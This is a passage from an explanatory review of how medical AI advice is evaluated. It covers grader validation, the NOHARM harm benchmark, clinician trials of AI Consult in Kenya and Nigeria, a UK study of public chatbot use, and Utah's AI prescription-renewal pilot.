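Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the model's, and recalculates agreement. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement rises by no more than 10%. If three clinicians had an alpha of 0.77, as in VERA-MH, their disagreement would be 0.23, so alpha with the model on the panel would have to stay above about 0.75.

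Across 20 sets of human ratings, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough. One dataset consisted of images with known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the pass or fail verdicts against them. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

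This is encouraging, but the test is easier to pass when the human raters agree poorly with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which is still very low for medical safety.

Some rules for accepting a model grader are easier to pass when the validation sample is small. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts its grader if the 95% interval for the grader's macro F1 includes the average of three senior physicians. A smaller sample widens the interval, so a grader that is worse than the physicians is more likely to pass. A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring evidence that the grader is not much worse. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a ten-model jury passed such a test when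 judging whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Its kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

These rules all measure average agreement, which can be high even if a grader misses the rare answers that could kill someone. For a test like VERA-MH, a better rule would set a minimum share of dangerous responses that the grader must catch. It would also need more data, because GPT-5.2's detection rate of 84.9% comes from 106 ratings. The true rate could be from about 77% to 90%, and the range is probably wider because many of those ratings came from the same conversations.

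## Rating harm and omissions: the NOHARM benchmark

In VERA-MH, clinicians read a finished conversation and judged how much harm it could do. For NOHARM, a test of medical advice, physicians instead rated dozens of possible actions for each patient in advance, including harmful ones (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). Software then checks which of those actions a model's answer recommends. The first version appeared in December 2025, and a thoroughly revised one with newer models followed in July 2026.

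### Building the list of actions

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the records. Physicians picked 149 candidates from a database of 16,399 consultations and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then reviewed each case, and a single rejection excluded it. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

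Each case also has ten variants, for a total of 1,000. A language model proposed changes, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose those that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details can change what a model recommends.

The researchers compiled the possible actions by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case. A physician, using two of the models, merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, then rated the actions. Three panel members rated each action independently, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

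NOHARM's nine-point scale combines two older ones. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, experts judge whether the expected benefits of an action outweigh its expected harms. The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies harm to patients as mild, moderate or severe, where severe harm includes shortened life and major lasting damage.

| Rating | Should a doctor do this? | Harm from getting it wrong |
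|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Severe if left out |
| 8 | Yes | Moderate if left out |
| 7 | Yes | Mild if left out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None recorded |
| 3 | No | Mild if done |
| 2 | No | Moderate if done |
| 1 | No | Severe if done |

A single number therefore expresses both whether a doctor should do something and how much it matters. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so many wasteful tests fall in the uncertain range.

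### From a consultation to a score

In an invented example, a primary care doctor asks a haematologist which iron tablets to give a 68-year-old man who is anaemic and low in iron but feels well. Iron deficiency in a man of this age can be the first sign of a slowly bleeding bowel cancer. The panel's ratings might look like this:

| Possible action | Ratings | Classification | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
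| Refer him for a colonoscopy and gastroscopy | 9, 9, 9 | Severe harm if left out | 24 |
| Start iron tablets | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate harm if left out | 8 |
| Repeat the blood count in four weeks | 7, 7, 7 | Mild harm if left out | 1 |
| Measure vitamin B12 | 5, 5, 5 | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| Give a blood transfusion | 2, 2, 2 | Moderate harm if done | 8 |

Harm counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. Otherwise the rating drops by one level, as it does here for the iron tablets.

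Suppose a model answers, "Start ferrous sulfate once daily, check his vitamin B12 and repeat the blood count in four weeks." The scores are:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended = 9 / 9.33 = 0.96

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions = 9 / 33 = 0.27

The answer's F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.43. But NOHARM gives zero to any answer with a severe error, including this one. An answer that only told the doctor to refer the man for both examinations would score 0.84. On HealthBench, by contrast, enough useful extras can offset a dangerous fault. NOHARM also reduces recall for answers longer than about 1,570 characters, to limit the advantage of long lists.

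Two models match each free-text answer to the list. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the actions from the answer and marks each listed action as fully, partly or not addressed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the matches. Neither model rates how harmful an action is, unlike the jurors of Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa. Wu and colleagues checked the matching against 1,410 labels from three physicians. The software agreed with the physicians at an average kappa of 0.804, and the physicians agreed with each other at 0.784. This kappa gives partial credit when one rater chooses "partly addressed" and another "fully addressed". The agreement supports using the software for matching, but the harm ratings depend entirely on the panel.

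### What 95.5% concordance means

Wu and colleagues report that the panel reached 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions. Concordance here is looser than unanimity, because three ratings count as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, even though one physician expects mild harm from leaving the action out, another moderate harm and the third severe harm.

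Any three ratings from 7 to 9 count as concordant, so three physicians who agreed that an action was appropriate and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random would be concordant every time. The 95.5% therefore shows mainly that the physicians agreed on what a doctor should and should not do. That is valuable, but it is weak evidence that they agreed on severity. The figure also excludes the uncertain actions, where disagreement seems most likely.

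For 84% of the actions, the ratings were within one point of each other. Ratings picked at random from 7 to 9 would be that close 56% of the time, so the physicians agreed on severity to some extent. But changing one rating by a single point can greatly change an answer's score. If one physician had rated the referral of the anaemic man 8 instead of 9, the same answer would have scored 0.68 instead of zero.

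The unanimity rule makes the published rates of severe harm more conservative. Suppose that each physician independently has an 80% chance of giving a 9 to an action that deserves one. All three would give a 9 to only 51% of these actions, and NOHARM would count omitting any of the others as moderate harm at most. Disagreement about severity therefore probably lowers the severe-harm rates more than it raises them. The physicians could still make the same mistakes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise.

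### Results from mid-2026

Wu and colleagues ran the main tests in May and June 2026, through the interfaces that software developers use. They focused on 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the share of cases in which each system's advice had the potential for severe harm. These are some of the results:

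| System | Potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask (clinical tool) | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| Glass Health (clinical tool) | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools, although AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a company announcement, presents LiSA as the best of them.

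Small gaps between the general models also mean little. The 1,100 tasks are 11 versions of each of 100 cases, and results on versions of the same case correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.85. The tasks therefore carry about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated cases, by the usual formula of 1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation). This gives GPT-5.5 a margin of error of about four or five percentage points either way.

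Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, gave slightly safer advice than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be chance, or Gemini 2.5 Pro may have benefited from being one of the eight models that proposed the list of actions. Among the stronger half of the models, scores on general benchmarks were almost unrelated to the rate of severe harm, so a hospital can't assume that the model with the best general scores gives the safest advice.

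People who use the ordinary products may also get worse advice than these figures suggest. In April and May 2026, the researchers entered a subset of the cases into the products by hand. Wherever they also had results from the developer interfaces, the products did worse, but the products may have changed between the two rounds of testing.

### Why most severe errors were omissions

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing, which here means offering only reassurance, fails almost entirely by omission, so roughly 37 of the 100 cases must contain an action that all three physicians considered critical. If 80% of each model's severe errors were omissions, GPT-5.5 left out a critical action in about a fifth of those cases, and Llama 4 Maverick in just over half.

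The test's design probably inflates the share of omissions somewhat. A harmful recommendation counts only if it is on the list, and newer models may recommend harmful actions that the eight older ones did not. The software can also count an action as missing when an answer implies it without stating it.

The low rate for AMBOSS LiSA suggests that the matching problem is limited. If the software missed 10% of the critical actions that answers contained, even a perfect system would appear to cause severe harm in about 3.7% of cases, more than LiSA's 2.9%. False omissions are therefore unlikely to add more than about three points to any system's rate, unless some models' advice is much less explicit than LiSA's. The finding also fits Asgari and colleagues' study of consultation notes, where major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations.

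Raters who see only the answer would probably have missed many of these errors, because a text doesn't show what it leaves out. The advice to the anaemic man, for example, is correct and clear, and it directly answers the question about iron tablets. A rater can find omissions in a summary by checking it against the original letter or transcript, but medical advice has no such source. NOHARM's list serves as the reference instead, so raters rely less on memory.

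The list also has gaps, because language models proposed the actions and physicians then merged them and checked that they were plausible. An action that a specialist would recommend but none of the eight models proposed is probably not on the list, so no model loses points for omitting it.

Some omissions also seem to depend on how people ask. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools. The general models could evidently have provided some of the information they had left out.

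### Potential harm is not actual harm

The percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. In the invented example, leaving out the colonoscopy harms the man only if he has cancer or another serious disease and nobody finds it in time. Suppose one in ten such men has cancer, and another doctor would catch half of those cancers in time. Twenty omissions would then lead to one harmful delay.

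The cases come from doctors who were unsure enough to ask a specialist, and physicians selected them for their detail and clinical significance, so they are not a random sample of medical questions. Wu and colleagues caution that the benchmark's rates do not estimate how often patients come to harm, which researchers can learn only by following patients.

Potential harm is still worth measuring because hospitals should be able to reject a system before it injures patients. Harm rates are most useful for comparing systems on the same cases. Comparing a system with doing nothing is less informative, since the realistic alternative is usually a generalist doctor working without AI.

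### Physicians working with GPT-5.4

To test that alternative, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study with 101 board-certified US physicians, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use search engines and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including commercial AI tools. The software scored all 606 plans against the same lists of rated actions.

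Plans from both conditions that allowed AI scored significantly higher than plans written without it. But the gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models on their own.

Many physicians hardly used the assistant. In the 220 cases where a physician sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, the median was one message, and physicians who sent more did no better. Physicians who used AI scored higher than those who did not, and this difference was larger than the difference between the assigned conditions. The comparison between users and non-users is weaker evidence, because physicians who chose to use AI may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

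The researchers also compared the plans with GPT-5.4's suggestions in more than 220 of these encounters. Physicians frequently left out suggestions that the specialists had rated as appropriate, but they also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had adopted the valuable suggestions, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' original plans and the AI's.

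That calculation gives an upper limit because it uses the specialists' ratings to pick out the good suggestions, whereas a physician at work has to tell the good from the bad. Some of the missing suggestions may also have mattered little, since the comparison included actions rated 7, whose omission would do only mild harm. Physicians may also not have written down routine steps that they would take anyway, though they received nearly the same instructions as the models, which should have reduced this problem.

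### Can a reviewer fill the gaps?

Hospitals that use AI often rely on a doctor to catch errors in its answers and add what is missing. The results give more reason to doubt that doctors will add what is missing than that they will catch errors. A reviewer can see a wrong dose and question it, but if the AI fails to recommend a colonoscopy, the reviewer has to think of it themselves. A generalist is a weak safeguard against omissions, especially on questions that generalists had referred to specialists.

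Reviewers can also make an answer worse by removing good advice. Suppose a model leaves out a critical action in 10% of cases, and its reviewer adds the missing action in 70% of those. If the reviewer changed nothing else, the omission rate would fall to 3%. But if the reviewer also removed the critical action from 10% of the answers that included it, another 9% of cases would lack it, bringing the total to 12%, slightly worse than with no review. With these invented figures, review reduces omissions only if the reviewer removes fewer than about 8% of the critical actions the model suggested.

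The crossover study tests this only indirectly, because the physicians wrote their own plans rather than checking finished ones. A suggestion from GPT-5.4 reached the plan only if the physician added it. If the AI wrote the plan and the physician edited it, good suggestions would stay unless the physician deleted them, so fewer would probably be lost. Bad suggestions would also stay by default, like the splint that one physician left in the emergency department draft.

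Another model can do some of the reviewing. Wu and colleagues had models revise or combine one another's answers, and some arrangements did better than the best single model. In all the leading arrangements, GPT-5.5 wrote the final version. But combining models without considering their order or relative strength could make the advice worse.

It might be simpler to give reviewers a short list of critical actions for common problems, so they don't have to rely on memory. For the anaemic man, one line about investigating the bowel would be enough. A hospital could test whether this works by deleting critical actions from sound plans, giving the plans to one group of reviewers with the list and another without it, and counting how many of the deleted actions each group restores.

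## From rated quality to patient outcomes: primary care in Kenya

A highly rated answer helps a patient only if someone reads it, makes a better decision because of it and gives the right treatment, and the treatment works. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in Nairobi where most of this happened. Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer, a clinician who sees patients alone but has less training than a doctor. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they type, prompted her to examine his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a sign of a heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started him on medication.

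An answer therefore affects a patient's outcome through how someone reads it, what they decide and what treatment the patient receives. Most of the ratings described so far concern only the answer.

### Models and doctors on written cases

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases that nurses had written. They tested GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma in July and August 2025. Six family physicians, working in pairs, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. These are some of the average scores, where higher is always better:

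| Quality | Doctors | Range for the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Logical structure and coherence | 2.96 | 4.30 to 4.73 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25 to 4.73 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Little unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

According to the article's results section, every model had a more than 90% chance of scoring at least 4 on each of the 11 qualities, though the abstract says "most". The doctors had an 11% chance of scoring at least 4 on omissions.

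The doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and could assume the nurse knew the basics. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines. The doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015, and a short note to a colleague will naturally leave out more. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were not equivalent and warn against treating the scores as evidence of better care.

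The researchers hid the source of each answer but did not ask the raters to guess it. They concede that length and structure may have revealed it. This seems likely, since raters in the German study of medicine advice recognised nearly all of ChatGPT's answers even though the difference in length was much smaller.

Agreement within the pairs was poor. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. The kappa paradox may explain some of the low values for the models, since most of their scores were 4 or 5. Such uniformly high scores also don't distinguish one good model from another, and a set of answers that averages 4.7 can include a few dangerous ones.

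### Good advice that clinicians did not use

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an earlier version of AI Consult, in which clinicians clicked a button to get advice from GPT-4o. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. They found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the answers, even though they judged that 99% followed local guidelines.

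In 62% of the visits, clinicians changed nothing in their notes after receiving the model's advice. The reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 visits, and the clinicians' changes fully or partly removed the risk in only 118 of these (22%). By contrast, the final notes at least partly reflected 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%).

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. That treatment would appear in the final notes even if the clinician had ignored the advice, whereas removing a risk required the clinician to change something.

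Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 so that it runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge red alerts before they continue. At first, 35% to 40% of visits still ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The model was the same throughout, so a rating of its answers would not have predicted this improvement.

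### Members of the public using chatbots

For people without medical training, the chain can break before the model answers. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, such as a search engine. The participants worked through medical scenarios written by doctors, and had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives these results:

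| | Relevant condition identified | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than those who didn't. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than chatbot users.

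Part of the problem was how people described their symptoms. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking immediate help. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

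Doctors normally ask questions to fill in missing information. A test that gives the model a complete description skips this step. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 outpatients.

Problems also arose after the chatbot answered. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users struggled to separate good information from bad when an answer contained both, and Science News reports that some ignored a correct diagnosis. Clear, fluent writing may make bad information harder to spot, since lay readers in the earlier experiments trusted inaccurate answers almost as much as accurate ones.

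The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. But the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is large enough that developers should have to show it has closed.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda and OpenAI tested the redesigned AI Consult, which used GPT-4o, in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

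After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that the unusually high starting rates may have inflated the reductions.

In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain this gap, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. If more than half of visits contained a treatment error but about 96% of the patients who answered felt better, most of these errors can't have made much difference to how people felt after a week. Some could still do harm in the longer term, for example by leaving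 high blood pressure untreated.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, kappa was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, so random disagreement would not make one group look better, but a shared preference for detailed notes could. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking and examination errors, where a reader of the notes can't tell whether a clinician failed to ask a question or failed to write down the answer.

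Two language models also rated the notes, and both sets of ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. With GPT-4.1, the reduction was 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because AI Consult is itself a language model that checks notes, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

Patients' reports can also be misleading. Patients who received medicines that physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotics they wanted. A tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care but appear worse, because more patients would seek care elsewhere.

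OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, so a trial with outside researchers and an independent panel was an important next step.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. The trial ran from April to July 2025, and AI Consult again used GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and some of the researchers worked for Penda. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the notes and the patients' outcomes without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

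The trial measured nearly every step of the chain:

| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Ratings of 1,000 outputs with red alerts | 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate; 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate |
| Reading and decision | Whether clinicians followed this advice | 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| Decision, as written down | Ratings of notes from 2,000 visits | Better with the tool; the odds of a higher rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high |
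| Treatment | Use of antibiotics and malaria drugs, and treatment of high blood pressure | No detectable difference |
| Result | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

Treatment failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital referral, a missed diagnosis and death. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

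Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment may have reversed the result because the two groups drew unevenly from the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. If treatment failures were more likely at clinics overrepresented in the AI group, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the tool reduces treatment failures.

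The results for treatment are also uncertain, because few patients had the relevant conditions. Average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the model's cost of 4 cents, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

### Why a real benefit could go unnoticed

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Smaller effects need far more patients. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is roughly:

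patients = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The trial's designers multiplied their sample by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, and allowed for losing 10% of patients. On those assumptions, the totals for both groups are:

| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Total patients needed |
|---|---|
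| 1% | About 8,000 |
| 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| 1.8% | About 240,000 |

Even a substantial improvement in clinicians' decisions might have a smaller effect than any of these. Suppose a treatment error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure. With errors in 57% of visits and an overall failure rate of 2%, reducing errors by seven percentage points would prevent about one failure in every 1,100 visits. A trial would need more than a million patients to detect an effect that small.

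Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, similarly says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better without treatment, so better reasoning may change few outcomes. The trial therefore does not show that the panel was wrong to rate the notes more highly. But its result would probably have been much the same if AI Consult had improved the notes but not the care.

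### Better notes or better care?

A study in Nigeria separated these possibilities by having a physician examine each patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that reviewers who see only the notes judge mainly whether the record is coherent. They can't detect a symptom that the health worker missed.

At two clinics in Kano, health workers saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using the written notes and test results.

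| Share of plans with any error | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | 63% | −16 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients, same 59 | 93% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Physicians who had examined the patients, all 450 rated | 64% | −1 point (not significant) |

The health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. Laboratory tests did not support this impression. After feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they detected no more cases of any of the three. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that matched the physician's plan.

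This is the best evidence here that raters can see an improvement in the notes that people who know the patient do not. It doesn't prove the academic physicians were wrong. Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term benefits of treating it, while those in the clinic may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The researchers also chose the 59 patients for their high or sharply changed harm ratings, so they were not a random sample.

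### When an outcome trial is worth the cost

Ratings are often enough to reject a tool. If physicians find that it regularly recommends dangerous doses, nobody should test it on patients. Ratings can also be enough when earlier research has established how the rated quality affects patient outcomes. For example, a hospital needs a reliable check that a discharge letter states the dose the ward intended, but it doesn't need a trial to show that the letter should.

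An outcome trial is more valuable when a tool will change the treatment of many people and its benefits must be weighed against extra tests, drugs or time. In the 2025 Penda study, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit and those without it spent 13.0, although the later trial found almost no difference. Researchers can reduce the number of patients needed by choosing a more common outcome. A trial of patients with high blood pressure could measure their blood pressure after six months, which would take far fewer patients to detect a modest benefit than counting deaths and hospital admissions.

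It often makes sense to start by testing the steps between rated quality and patient outcomes. The Nigerian study included 660 patients and the Oxford study 1,298 participants, and both found problems that ratings of the answers alone would have missed. Such studies can be much larger when people take part online. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker, partly to test whether prompting the model to ask follow-up questions improves its diagnoses.

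Even very large outcome trials may be affordable if clinics give a tool to randomly chosen clinicians and use data they already collect. Bilal Mateen, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Penda could reach that number in about two years at the 2025 study's visit and response rates. Following up everyone would shorten that to about nine months, so better follow-up would be worth funding.

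By the end of a two-year trial, though, the clinics would probably want to use a newer model. They could have physicians compare its advice with that of the model in the trial and switch only if the new advice was at least as good. This would be much cheaper than another trial. But the physicians would need to examine some of the patients themselves, because the Nigerian results suggest that ratings based on notes alone could favour a model that improves only the paperwork.

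## Physician review as a condition for autonomy: Utah's prescription pilot

Utah uses physicians' ratings to help decide when an AI may renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. On 6 January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic would use AI to renew medicines for people with chronic conditions. The announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), described the pilot as the first of its kind approved by a US state.

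The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test a product. Federal law still applies, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Which renewals the AI may handle

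The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, including vitamin D, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

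A patient first proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database. The AI then asks what the drug is for and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

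Physicians' involvement shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has issued the renewal |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases the AI passed to a physician |

Under the agreement, the first phase covers the first 250 patients in the whole system. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the total as 250 patients. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* contradicts the agreement, describing the phase as the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

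Whether the review requirement applies to each class of drug or to the whole list matters for the riskier drugs. The agreement sorts the list into nine classes, so a requirement for each class would have meant 2,250 reviews. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, physicians would review about seven renewals for these drugs in the first phase. Even if all seven were sound, the true rate of serious errors in that class could be as high as 35%, with 95% confidence.

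### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every renewal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%.

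As shares of all requests, the results are:

| | Physician: ready to renew | Physician: needs more attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI: renew | 65.5% | 6.5% |
| AI: pass to a physician | 8.7% | 19.3% |

The AI and the physicians therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests, for a kappa of roughly 0.61. The 6.5% matters most for safety, because the AI would have issued those renewals without the information a physician wanted.

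Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They had a stake in the result, and checking recommendations the AI had already made may have made them more likely to agree. The state has begun an independent review. This improves on the original plan, which Stanford Law School criticised in March for including no independent evaluation.

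Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favourable figure of 97% for the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one considered appropriate. But only the disputed cases went to a second physician, who sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them. If second physicians had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first ones, had asked for more information in 9%, they would have questioned about 6% that the first physicians approved, as well as the 3% that both questioned. Both would then have approved only 85% of the renewals, and they would have agreed with each other on 88%.

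That estimate fits the state's own summary. Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

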